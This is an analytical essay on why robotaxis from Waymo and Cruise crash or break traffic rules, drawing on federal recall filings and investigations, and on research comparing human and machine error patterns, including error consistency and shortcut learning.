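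Waymo attributes the error to the pickup's angle rather than to its facing backwards. Because the pickup was being towed backwards, its steerable front wheels were at the back. They were turned, so the pickup travelled at a constant angle, off to one side of the tow truck. Most things on tow follow roughly in line. If the software predicted that the pickup would do the same, it would also have predicted that the robotaxi's lane was about to clear. That would explain the crash, but Waymo disclosed only that the software may have predicted the pickup's motion incorrectly.

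The second collision is in some ways more worrying than the first, because two robotaxis with the same software are likely to make the same mistake in the same situation. Errors that several systems tend to make together are called correlated errors. By contrast, if a human driver had a 1 in 1,000 chance of misjudging such a pickup, and two drivers came across it separately, the chance that both would misjudge it would be about 1 in a million.

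Identical software also makes repairs easier. Waymo began releasing an update nine days after the collisions, and all 444 affected systems had it by January 12. The company called the situation "exceptionally rare" and discussed it with NHTSA five times before deciding in February 2024 that it warranted a recall. The fault was in prediction, but Waymo did not disclose whether it was in a learned model.

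### A pole, chains and gates

Waymo's cars have also hit stationary or nearly stationary objects. On May 21, 2024, an empty robotaxi hit a wooden utility pole in Phoenix while pulling over at low speed in an alley. The Drive's *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis to Give Telephone Poles a Higher Damage Score* (2024) describes a row of poles at street level, inside yellow lines.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that had to hold at once:

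- The pole was within the boundaries of the road, and the map had no hard road edge between it and the surface the car could drive on.
- The perception software had given the pole a "low damage score".
- The pole was in the car's intended path, for example because the car was pulling over.
- Nothing else near the pole would have made the car steer clear.

Waymo does not define the damage score. Presumably it estimates how much harm hitting the object would do, so that the car does not brake hard for a plastic bag. A utility pole should score high on any such scale. The last condition suggests that Waymo's cars may sometimes have stayed clear of other poles only because they were avoiding something next to the poles.

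In *The Waymo Utility Pole Crash* (2024), Koopman asks why peer review, simulation and road testing did not catch the low score. He suspects that the car could drive down the middle of the alley without trouble, and that the fault appeared only when it pulled over. Testing could miss the fault partly because it required four conditions at once. If each condition held independently in one of every 20 encounters with a pole, all four would coincide once in 160,000 encounters. But the conditions are not independent. In an alley with a row of similar poles and no road edge on the map, some of them may hold for every pole, so a single pullover could be enough.

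Waymo changed the software, added hard road edges near poles to the map, and updated all 672 affected systems by June 6. The company told The Robot Report that the crash was "a mapping and software issue". The mapping issue was the missing edge. Waymo has not said whether the damage score came from a learned model or a value someone had set.

Waymo's problem with hitting chains and gates took much longer to fix. In May 2024, NHTSA asked Waymo about seven such collisions since December 2022, and Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) adds nine more, the last in December 2024. None of the 16 injured anyone. Waymo wrote that it had already identified the problem and was working on it when NHTSA began its inquiry. It rolled out the main update to its whole fleet, then 1,212 systems, between November 7 and December 26, 2024. Waymo says the update "significantly reduced the likelihood"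 of such collisions, a weaker claim than Cruise made about the bus.

Waymo attributes these collisions to how the software detected the object or how it responded, so the fault could be in perception, planning or both. A thin chain may be physically hard to detect. If a lidar's neighbouring pulses are a tenth of a degree apart, they are about 5 centimetres apart at 30 metres, and the chain could fall between them. A gate is much larger, so a car that hits one has more likely failed to treat it as a barrier. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) similarly attributes the company's freeway errors to not recognising construction zones, to wrong priorities, or to both.

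### What went wrong, and where

In at least five of the six cases, the sensors had registered the object before the car hit it or, in the October crash, dragged it. The chains and gates may be the exception. Blocked lidar contributed to the October crash, but a camera still had the pedestrian's legs in view. Most of these errors arose from how the software handled the data, so better sensors alone would probably not have prevented them.

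Most of these cases are hard to assign to a single stage. Only the bus and the pickup look like failures of prediction alone. In Tempe, in the October crash and in the Phoenix alley, several things had to go wrong together. In the October crash, misjudging which side of the car the person was on would not have mattered if the car had been designed to stay put after any collision with a person. In Phoenix, a map with the correct road edge would have kept the robotaxi away from the pole, even though the software had given the pole the wrong damage score.

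There is less evidence about the learned models than public discussion of these crashes might suggest. In all five recalls, the company responsible entered "NR", for "not reported", in the federal recall form's field for the cause of the defect. This includes the official version of the October recall, Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023). In its letter about the pickup, *ADS Software Error May Cause Crash* (2024), NHTSA told Waymo to amend its report with details of the component involved. The amended version names the software but still gives no cause.

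Only the Tempe crash and the October crash have published investigations based on the car's own data. In both, investigators found that rules written by engineers had made the outcome much worse, and they did not find that any component had broken. Koopman calls this a functional insufficiency, meaning that the system works as designed but the design is inadequate for the situation. Learned models may have caused the original misjudgement in any of the six cases, but nobody outside the companies can currently show that they did.

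The time to a first fix also varied. Waymo and Cruise released updates for the bus, the pickup and the pole within nine days, and in each case the company could describe the narrow conditions that caused the error. Chains and gates come in many shapes, and the main update for them came almost two years after the first collision that NHTSA cited. A quick fix is reassuring about the particular bus or pickup, but it is weak evidence that the cars will handle the next unusual vehicle, because it is unclear from the recall reports whether the update corrected a general weakness or only the case at hand.

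| Case | What the software got wrong | Stage | Learned model or engineering choice | First fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian with bicycle, 2018 | What she was and where she was going | All three | Engineers chose to discard her history and delay braking; cause of the changing labels unknown | 9 months, with road testing halted |
| Articulated bus, March 2023 | That it would keep moving | Prediction | Not disclosed | 2 days |
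| Pedestrian under the car, October 2023 | Where she was | Perception, then planning | Engineers chose the pullover rule, and the map had an error; cause of the wrong position unknown | About 1 month, on test cars |
| Pickup under tow, December 2023 | How it would move | Prediction | Not disclosed | 9 days |
| Utility pole, May 2024 | How much damage it could do | Perception, with a gap in the map | Map was incomplete; source of the damage score not disclosed | 8 days |
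| Chains and gates, 2022 to 2024 | Not specified | Perception, planning or both | Not disclosed | 23 months after the first cited collision |

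## Why have robotaxis driven past school buses and into floods and closed roads?

In the crashes described so far, the software misjudged what an object was, where it was or how it would move. Waymo's recalls since late 2025 mostly concern cars that detected an important part of the scene but still drove on when they should have stopped or kept out. A car can detect water on a road without working out that it may be too deep to cross, or it can work that out and drive in anyway because its planning rules favour slowing down over stopping. It is often unclear from the public documents whether such a failure came from detection, understanding or a planning rule.

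### School buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus when its red lights flash and a stop sign swings out from its side. They must stay stopped until these signals turn off.

On September 22, 2025, a Waymo robotaxi in Atlanta came out of a side street on the right of a school bus that was letting students off. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the notice that opened the federal investigation, the car stopped at first, then swung right to miss the front corner of the bus. It turned left across the front of the bus, close to the students, and drove off along the bus's left side past the extended stop arm. The arm was on the far side of the bus, so the car's view of it may have been blocked when the car first stopped, but that cannot explain why the car kept going after it rounded the front.

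In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software on 3,067 cars and explained why its cars had driven past school buses. According to the recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo designed its cars to keep out of the way of "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. While a car was waiting for a school bus, the software could classify the car as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle. The car then moved off to clear the way while the bus still had its signals on.

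This feature had been in the software for some time without causing the problem, which began with a release dated August 20, 2025. That release changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do, and most of the fleet was running it by mid-September. Waymo knew of 12 citations for the resulting behaviour, from September 25 to November 14.

In these cases the car had detected the bus, since it was stopping for it. Its prediction that the bus was waiting for it to move was probably wrong, because a bus that is loading children usually isn't. The planning priority was certainly wrong, because the car should have stayed still even if it had been in the way. Waymo's remedy changed that priority, so the car now puts staying still for a bus with its signals on ahead of getting out of another vehicle's way. Waymo has not disclosed whether the new prediction method was a learned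 model, but its engineers had chosen the priority, or at least had set out to produce it.

It is less clear that this explains what happened in Atlanta, because the first event that Waymo lists may be a different incident. Both took place on the same day, but the car in Waymo's account slowed to 5 mph, whereas NHTSA describes a car that stopped. Waymo also found its event through its own monitoring, while NHTSA learned of the Atlanta one from the media.

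### The school-bus fix

Waymo installed the update between November 5 and November 17, 2025. By November 24, the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 illegal passes. Five happened after Waymo reassured the district about its software updates in a November 5 letter, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Some of those five cars may not yet have received the update. But The Washington Times (2025) reported that Austin officials knew of at least three incidents after the rollout had finished.

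The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road when students were travelling to and from school. Tanya Topka, an official at NHTSA, asked the company whether it would do so in an email published as *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025). Axios reported in *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) that Waymo refused because it believed its recent fixes were enough.

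On November 9, 2026, NHTSA opened a "recall query", an inquiry into whether a recall has worked, covering 2,895 Waymo cars, because most of the known incidents had happened after the company finished installing the remedy. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) mentions the 19 Austin violations and six in Atlanta. At most five of the 19 followed the update, so NHTSA must know of a good many later incidents beyond these 25.

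The update may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them happened after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the update, whereas Waymo's cars then drove for roughly nine months of school time before the query. If the update had cut the monthly number of incidents by three quarters, those nine months would still have produced 2.25 times the old monthly number, compared with 2 times in the two months before the update. The fleet was also growing. The later incidents do show that the update did not eliminate the problem, but they may have several causes. In one Austin incident in January 2026, a remote worker wrongly told the car that the bus's signals were off.

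Nobody outside Waymo can calculate what share of stopped school buses its cars pass illegally. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, roughly estimates that they illegally pass school buses perhaps ten times as often as human drivers do, while Waymo maintains that its cars do better than people. Checking either claim requires knowing how many stopped school buses the cars have met. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, put its school-bus encounters at "thousands" a week, according to Education Week (2026), but that could include moving buses. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked how many stopped school buses each car had encountered, how the software detects and classifies them, and when, if ever, Waymo's design allows a car to pass one.

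The number of violations is uncertain too. Koopman points out that Austin's buses have cameras that record passing cars, while the Atlanta reports depend on someone happening to notice. A city may therefore record few violations because few of its buses have cameras.

Waymo reported no collisions in the incidents that the recall covers, and said the cars' sensors and their ability to avoid people were fully working as they passed the buses. A car that wrongly sets off but still brakes for a child is much less dangerous than one that doesn't brake. But drivers have to stay stopped partly because a child may step out from in front of the bus, where the bus can hide the child from a passing car's sensors. In one of the Austin incidents, the car set off while a student was still crossing the street.

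### Floodwater

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi on a flooded road with a 40 mph speed limit detected water that might be impassable, but slowed down and kept going, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles for the defect, saying that on faster roads its cars "may slow but not stop" when they detect such water.

The car detected the water, and its error was to keep driving when it may not have been able to measure the depth. Cameras and lidar mainly register the water's surface. People can't see the depth either, so they have to judge it from signs such as a half-covered kerb or a stranded car, or else turn back.

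The level of doubt at which a car should stop depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose that stopping does 1 unit of harm, through delay and the risk of being hit from behind, and that driving into deep water does 500. Stopping is then the better choice whenever the chance of deep water is above 1 in 500. When a car is unsure about a hazard, slowing down is often a sensible compromise, because a slower car has more time to react and does less damage if it hits something. But slowing down works badly for floods, because it needlessly delays the car in shallow water and doesn't keep it out of deep water.

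This looks like a failure of a planning rule, which could explain why the problem was limited to faster roads. Stopping on a fast road is itself dangerous, so the software may have needed stronger evidence before stopping there. But Waymo left the cause field blank in its filing, and the software may instead have underestimated how likely the water was to be impassable.

Waymo first tried to keep its cars away from such places. On the day of the incident, it limited where and when they could drive by adding weather restrictions and changing their maps. When NHTSA acknowledged the recall, it noted that the final remedy was still under development. The interim measures should help in a forecast storm, but they would help less if a water main burst on a dry day, when the car would have to respond correctly by itself.

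### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars entered closed parts of freeways in the spring of 2026, and again in the autumn after the company updated their software. The table combines Waymo's recall filing, as amended on July 2, 2026, with later accounts in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) and *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026).

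| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | Six incidents in Phoenix in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones; Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has improved the response to closures |
| May 18 | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into closed lanes; Waymo restricts freeway driving again the next day |
| June 16 to 29 | Waymo updates the software under a recall of 3,871 vehicles and begins returning to freeways on June 25 |
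| October 1 to November 6 | Eight more incidents in closed lanes |
| November 6 | Waymo releases an update to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes" |
| November 9 | Three cars enter lanes closed off with cones |
| November 11 | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| November 19 | Waymo files a new recall covering 4,488 vehicles |

The incidents in Phoenix look like failures of recognition, since Waymo wrote that the cars "did not recognize" the ramp-closure signs. Waymo did not say whether the cars failed to detect the signs or detected them without determining that the ramp was closed.

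The seven Bay Area cars, which all entered closed lanes on the same day, are another case of correlated errors. Waymo said the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. If the priorities were wrong, a car might enter a closed lane to avoid something in an open one. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the cars, told The Washington Times (2026) that the car "started freaking out" near a merge. His account fits the explanation about priorities, though a passenger can't tell what the software had recognised.

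The June update addressed both possibilities. It improved the cars' recognition of construction zones and gave the zones more weight against other hazards. It also made cars slow down when they detected that they might already be in a zone, and Waymo made more remote assistance available for cars that had entered one. But recognition was still part of the problem five months later. In the November filing, which Wilkins quotes, Waymo described the defect as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes.

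California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decided that Waymo's freeway driving posed "an imminent hazard to public safety". The three cars of November 9 had driven into an active work zone on Highway 101 near Burlingame. The department complained that this had happened despite earlier restrictions and corrective actions, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). Waymo has to provide evidence that its driverless cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones and emergency vehicles before they can return to freeways. Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026) reports that Waymo can keep testing on freeways in the meantime with a trained specialist in the car.

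Waymo replied that the incidents the DMV cited had caused no collisions or injuries. Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* reports the same of the 13 incidents in the spring, and it is also true of all 11 in October and November. But 24 incidents are too few to show that driving into a closed lane is safe. If each incident independently had a 12 percent chance of ending in a collision, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of seeing no collisions in 24. The record is therefore compatible with a risk as high as one collision in every eight or nine incidents, and a collision at freeway speed with someone working on foot would probably be fatal.

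As of November 30, Waymo was still working on a final remedy. Its interim measure was to keep its driverless cars off freeways altogether.

### Police instructions

The DMV's other complaint concerned Interstate 280, where a Waymo car tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles during a "traffic break". Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in a traffic break, a patrol car turns on its lights and weaves slowly across every lane to hold back traffic while crews clear debris or deal with a crash ahead. The Waymo car drove briefly onto the shoulder to get past, until the police blocked it.

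The car had presumably detected the patrol vehicles, since it tried to go around them. But it treated them as slow traffic, when the officers were swerving to signal that drivers should stay behind. Hogan had never heard of a traffic break before moving to California and was confused by the first one, but still slowed down and stayed behind. Even a driver who doesn't know the rule can guess that an officer swerving across the road with lights on doesn't want to be overtaken.

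On November 19, the day it filed the closed-lane recall, Waymo filed another for the same 4,488 vehicles, about officers who direct traffic by hand at intersections. This recall followed a collision, so Waymo's reply about the school buses and the closed lanes does not apply to it. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), the car had followed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. Together, these accounts suggest that the car stopped when the officer told it to and moved off once it could no longer see the officer.

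If so, the car detected the signal and interpreted it correctly, but wrongly treated the instruction as lasting only while the officer was visible. A person told to wait keeps waiting when a passing truck blocks their view of the officer. Uber's software in Tempe similarly lost useful information when it discarded a pedestrian's past positions each time it relabeled her.

The remedy is hard to design because a car that discards the officer's instruction too soon drives into crossing traffic, while one that keeps following it too long sits at the intersection after the officer has left. Waymo finished installing its update on November 6 but has not publicly explained how the new software determines when an instruction has ended.

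### Why these scenes are hard

Much of what a driver has to know in these scenes is convention, which can't be worked out from the shape of the objects. Koopman gives the example of a stop sign. A driver stops at a sign on a post, then goes when the way is clear. If the sign is on a school bus, the driver has to wait until the bus folds it away, and if a crossing guard is holding it, until the guard lets traffic through. Software that had learned only the usual rule would stop for a school bus and then drive on, as several Waymo cars did. Koopman considers this the sort of error to expect from a system trained end to end, though he warns that nobody has yet established the root cause. Waymo says the car was trying to get out of the bus's way. Video could not show which explanation is correct, because the car would behave the same in either case.

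The meaning of a traffic cone also depends on its context. Road crews may place cones many metres apart, so a car can fit between them, and its sensors will correctly register the gap as empty. The lane beyond is still closed, because a row of cones stands for a continuous barrier. A single cone that has rolled into the road means only that drivers should steer around it. To tell these situations apart, the software has to interpret the cones together with any signs, workers and parked machinery, and if the lane is closed, it has to treat open road as forbidden. Waymo built the slower, Gemini-trained component of its system to interpret unusual scenes like these. The company's filings on the school buses, the flood and the spring freeway incidents do not mention this component, so they do not show whether it failed or was used at all.

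Rarity is a common explanation for such errors, and it fits some of these cases better than others. Deep floods and traffic breaks are rare enough that a fleet may record few examples to learn from. School buses are not rare if Waymo's cars meet them thousands of times a week, although particular arrangements may be, such as a bus approached from a side street with its stop arm on the far side. However, the defect that Waymo described in December could occur with an ordinary bus, because it arose when two reasonable aims conflicted and the software put the wrong one first.

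The June filing raises the same possibility, that avoiding other hazards conflicted with staying out of a closed lane. A system with n separate aims has n(n − 1)/2 pairs that might conflict, so 40 aims would give 780 pairs, before counting conflicts among three or more. Most pairs will never matter, and engineers can settle many of the others in advance. But the aims that conflicted at the school buses had caused no harm together until Waymo changed how its software made predictions, so an update can make a harmless conflict dangerous even if nobody changes either aim.

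## Do these errors really differ in kind from human errors?

People drive into floodwater and past stopped school buses, though these errors look strange when a robotaxi makes them. In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) argue, mainly from language models, that AI is uneven in how it fails as well as how often, and they describe one such failure as "alien". To find out whether this is true of cars, we need to compare their errors with those of human drivers under fair conditions.

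### Why people crash

Many crashes happen to people who know how to drive safely and usually do. A driver who reads a message for two seconds at 40 mph travels 36 metres without watching the road. Alcohol slows reactions and impairs judgment, and a tired driver may react late or fall asleep. Speeding leaves less time to react, and the braking distance from 60 mph is four times that from 30. In most of these cases, the same driver would probably have coped if sober, rested and paying attention.

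Other human errors are more systematic than momentary lapses. Even an attentive driver waiting to turn may look straight at an approaching motorcycle and still pull out in front of it, perhaps because drivers mostly look out for cars.

Supporters of driverless cars often cite an NHTSA statistic that human drivers cause 94 percent of crashes. Cummings points out in IEEE Spectrum that NHTSA's report called the driver's error "the last event in the crash causal chain" and warned readers not to treat it as the cause. Suppose a driver takes an unlit bend too fast on worn tyres and leaves the road. The driver's error puts the crash among the 94 percent, even if a street light or new tyres would have prevented it.

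The figure therefore doesn't mean that letting software drive would eliminate 94 percent of crashes, because it leaves out the crashes that people prevent and the new errors that software would make. Cummings argues that automation moves human error from the end of the chain of events to the beginning, when people write the code. In the Tempe crash, an investigator who looked only for the last error might identify the operator's glance away from the road and miss Uber's decision to discard the pedestrian's tracking history.

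### Measuring shared errors

Vision researchers can compare human and machine errors more directly, by showing both the same pictures. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a measure called error consistency, which is how far two observers err on the same items, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. They calculate it with Cohen's kappa, an older statistic for agreement between raters:

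κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two observers agree on a picture if both get it right or both get it wrong. Suppose each is right on 90 pictures out of 100. Both are right on 85 and both are wrong on 5, so they agree on 90 percent of the pictures. Each also makes 5 errors that the other avoids. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be right on about 81 (0.9 × 0.9) and both wrong on about 1 (0.1 × 0.1), so they would agree on about 82 percent by chance.

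κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

These observers share half of their errors, compared with the tenth expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means their errors overlap no more than chance would predict, and a kappa of 1 means they err on exactly the same pictures.

A difference in accuracy can also produce a low kappa. If one observer is right on 90 of 100 pictures and the other on 70, they can agree on 80 at most, even if the better observer errs only where the worse one does. They would agree on 66 by chance, so kappa can't exceed 0.41. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) concludes that such differences explain at least part of the low consistency between people and machines in the 2020 study.

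*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) examines the noise that small samples add to kappa. Two observers who are each right three quarters of the time, and whose errors are unrelated, will usually have a kappa between about −0.15 and 0.15 on 160 pictures. Kappa also depends only on whether each answer is right, so a person who mistakes a cat for a dog and a machine that mistakes it for an oven count as agreeing.

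### From near zero to partial overlap

In the 2020 study, people and 16 image-recognition networks sorted pictures into 16 categories, such as car and chair. Each of the main experiments had ten people, who saw each picture for a fifth of a second. The pictures included 160 line drawings, 160 silhouettes and 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. People agreed with one another well beyond chance, but agreement between people and networks was close to chance (kappa near zero) for the line drawings and the mixed images. The networks were more consistent with one another than people were, even though they made more errors.

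A year later, a larger study, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021), tested 90 people and 52 models on 17 sets of altered images, collecting 85,120 human responses. The best models were now more accurate than people on most of the sets, but they still made errors on different images. In many cases, models trained on ten to a thousand times more images made errors that overlapped more with people's errors.

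Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, give more recent results for the same set of tests.

| Observer | Average kappa with people | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | 0.43 | 72% |
| ViT-22B, a very large image model | 0.26 | 80% |
| OpenCLIP, trained on images with captions | 0.28 | 78% |
| Imagen, an image generator used as a classifier | 0.31 | 71% |
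| OpenCLIP, given blurred images | 0.37 | 72% |

If two observers were each 90 percent accurate, a kappa of 0.43 would mean they shared about 49 percent of their errors, and 0.28 would mean they shared about 35 percent. These models' errors therefore overlap a good deal with people's, though less than people's errors overlap with one another's. *LAION-C* (2025), a newer test for models trained on images from across the web, found kappas between people and models of 0.15 to 0.45 and described the remaining differences as "still quite large".

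The most accurate model is not always the most humanlike. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) tested how people and models group the parts of an image. SigLIP, an image model, was more accurate than people, but the correlation between its correct answers and the share of people who got each item right was only 0.53, compared with 0.81 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. People also differed from one another. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, averaged 0.49 between two people but ranged from 0.15 to 0.81, so some pairs agreed only slightly more than they would have by chance.

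Some of the difference between people's errors and machines' errors may be unavoidable if machines are to do better than people. Wolff and colleagues calculate that, on their tests, a model's kappa with people can reach at most 0.67, when the model is about as accurate as a person. As a model's accuracy approaches 100 percent, its kappa has to approach zero, because it no longer makes most of the errors that people make. A robotaxi that avoided every typical human crash and had only a few strange ones would also score near zero, even though it would be safer than a human driver.

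### Firestone's objection

The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020) that researchers often compare people and machines unfairly. Competence is what a system can do, and performance is what it does under particular test conditions. A student who knows the material may still fail an exam if the print is too small to read. Firestone proposed making comparisons fairer by giving machines human limitations, giving people machine limitations, or adapting the task to each.

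The table's row for blurred images reports a test of this kind. People who see a picture for a fifth of a second take in little fine detail, while a model normally receives all of it. When Wolff and colleagues blurred the images given to OpenCLIP, its kappa with people rose from 0.28 to 0.37, and its accuracy fell to the human level. They chose the amount of blur that worked best on the same test, which could have inflated the result, but a filter based on separate measurements of human eyesight worked almost as well, with a kappa of 0.365. Part of the apparent difference in how people and the model see therefore came from the amount of detail each received.

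The choice of test items can also create a difference. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) discusses an experiment in which researchers cropped or coarsened photographs until most people no longer recognised the object. Between the last recognisable version and the next one, human recognition fell by 71 percentage points, but machine recognition fell by only 14. The researchers concluded that people use visual features that machines lack, but they had chosen the images by where people failed. On images chosen by where a machine failed, the machine had the larger drop. Lists of strange robotaxi errors may have the same bias, because people notice the cases that would have been easy for them.

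Firestone's distinction also helps to separate different kinds of driverless-car errors. A drunk driver has the competence to drive safely but fails to use it. The Waymo cars that stopped for a school bus and then moved off to clear the way were similar in that they could detect the bus and stop for it. Uber's software in Tempe had a deeper limitation, because it was not designed to assign a goal, such as crossing the road, to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. Both kinds of error can injure people, but they differ in what else is likely to go wrong and how hard the fault is to fix.

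Nobody appears to have published a kappa for driving errors. Serious errors are so rare that researchers would need to compare a person and a car in a huge number of the same situations. If each made one error in 10,000 encounters, a million encounters would give about 100 errors each, and only 0.01 would be expected to coincide by chance. Kappa would be almost exactly the share of errors they had in common. Researchers could collect enough errors by showing difficult recorded scenes to people and to driving software in a simulator, though people may drive differently when they know nobody can get hurt.

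### An always-attentive driver

Waymo compares its cars with a mathematical model of a driver who is sober, awake and always looking at the danger. The company calls this model NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". In *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), Kusano, Beatty and colleagues acknowledge that no such driver exists, since everyone looks away from the road at times.

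The model first has to decide when the driver's reaction time begins. In ordinary traffic, as *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) explains, there is often no obvious starting signal. The model starts the clock when something contradicts what the driver expected, such as a car ahead braking hard. It then calculates a response time from data on real drivers who had their eyes on the road:

response time = a + b × ramp-up time

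Ramp-up time is how long the surprising event takes to unfold. With invented values of 0.5 seconds for *a* and 0.6 for *b*, a driver would respond after 0.62 seconds to a danger that developed over 0.2 seconds, and after 1.7 seconds to one that developed over 2 seconds. Waymo uses a lower value of *a* for pedestrians and cyclists, so its cars have to match a faster driver in those cases.

Finally, the model simulates braking, swerving left and swerving right, and picks the one with the best outcome. That gives the imaginary driver an advantage over real people, who have to choose without knowing how each option will turn out.

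Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* (2022) applied a model of an attentive driver to simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The modeled driver avoided 62.5 percent of the collisions, and Waymo's software avoided 75 percent. Both percentages are multiples of one-eighth, which suggests a small set of crashes, so the difference is weak evidence that the software avoids collisions better than an attentive driver. The modeled driver's result does support the idea that many human crashes are due to lapses, since a driver who was merely alert and sober would have avoided more than half of these.

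However, the comparison covers only conflicts that another road user starts, so it leaves out a robotaxi that enters a closed lane by itself. Kusano and colleagues also avoid filling their tests with situations that the attentive driver would handle easily, and they rely on other methods to find new kinds of software failure there. An unhumanlike error would occur in exactly those situations. The model can show that a car reacts better than an attentive person to someone else's mistake, but it shows little about whether the car makes mistakes that such a person would not.

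### The Santa Monica crash

Waymo applied the model to a January 2026 crash in which its robotaxi hit a child near a school. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account based on video from the school and the car. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last of five cars queuing at a stop sign. She crossed quickly between that car and the large SUV in front of it, and the Waymo, coming the other way at 17 mph, braked but hit her. According to Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*, police said she was outside an available crosswalk and away from the crossing guard.

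Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) does not show how the company calculated the attentive driver's impact speed of about 14 mph, and the NTSB has not yet confirmed Waymo's figure of under 6 mph for its own car. If both braked at 7 metres per second squared and hit her at the same spot, the difference between 6 and 14 mph would mean that the attentive driver began braking about 0.3 seconds later than the car, which is a plausible advantage for a computer.

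Koopman objects in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that the model starts too late. A child stepping out between vehicles is a predictable danger during school drop-off, Koopman argues, so a careful driver would have been more cautious before the child came into view. Koopman adds that reacting quickly is only part of avoiding a crash.

A slightly lower speed could have prevented this crash. Under steady braking, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount over each metre. A car that slows from 17 mph to 6 mph could therefore have stopped in the same distance from

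√(17² − 6²) ≈ 15.9 mph.

The crash happened in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph school zone. If the Waymo had still been travelling at 15 mph and had reacted just as fast, it would probably have stopped just short of her. The attentive driver starts braking later and, by the same calculation, could have stopped in time from 9.6 mph. The actual figure would be slightly higher, because a slower car also travels less distance before the brakes take effect.

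It is unclear whether the Waymo was being cautious. It was driving 8 mph below the limit, but that may be because it had just turned a corner. Waymo's simulations of the Chandler crashes suggest that its software can anticipate danger. In them, the software prevented more than half of the avoidable collisions without an emergency manoeuvre, for example by slowing early to let another car turn. In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), NHTSA asks how the software is meant to behave around schools at drop-off and pick-up times, and the answer may help to show whether the car was being cautious.

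Even if the Waymo was going too fast for the conditions, human drivers often make the same mistake, so the crash is poor evidence that robotaxis make errors unlike those of human drivers.

### The same error for different reasons

The school buses are a harder case, because people and robotaxis both pass them illegally, and in Austin they passed the same one. A kappa calculated from such encounters would count a human driver and a robotaxi that both passed a bus as agreeing, whatever their reasons. But a person may pass because of impatience, distraction or ignorance of the law. The fault that Waymo described in its recall could make a car that had already stopped set off again to get out of the bus's way. An attentive person who had stopped for the children would be unlikely to do that, so the error is unhumanlike even though the violation is common.

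Robotaxi errors are also more likely than human ones to be correlated, as when two Waymos hit the same towed pickup. Current AI models that interpret images and text tend to repeat their errors too. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) tested six of them three times each on the same 300 path-following puzzles. Kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, ranged from 0.64 to 0.96 between runs of the same model. When two runs both failed on a puzzle, they gave the same wrong sequence of colours in 42 to 74 percent of cases, although eight colours can be arranged in 40,320 orders. The study did not test people, who may also repeat their own mistakes. But a city's human drivers differ in their habits and in how much they have slept, whereas thousands of robotaxis may be running the same software release.

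## How far does shortcut learning explain these errors?

Shortcut learning is the best-known explanation of how a system can handle thousands of ordinary trucks correctly and then misjudge one that is being towed. The system learns a rule that works on its training data and in the usual tests but fails when conditions change. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) used the idea to connect many failures, such as those of networks that recognised cows on grass but not on a beach. To apply it to a robotaxi, we need some evidence that the faulty part of the software was learned and that it relied on the wrong feature.

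### Many rules fit the same data

Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures arranged the same way. When the stars and moons appeared in other places, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned to tell them apart by position rather than shape.

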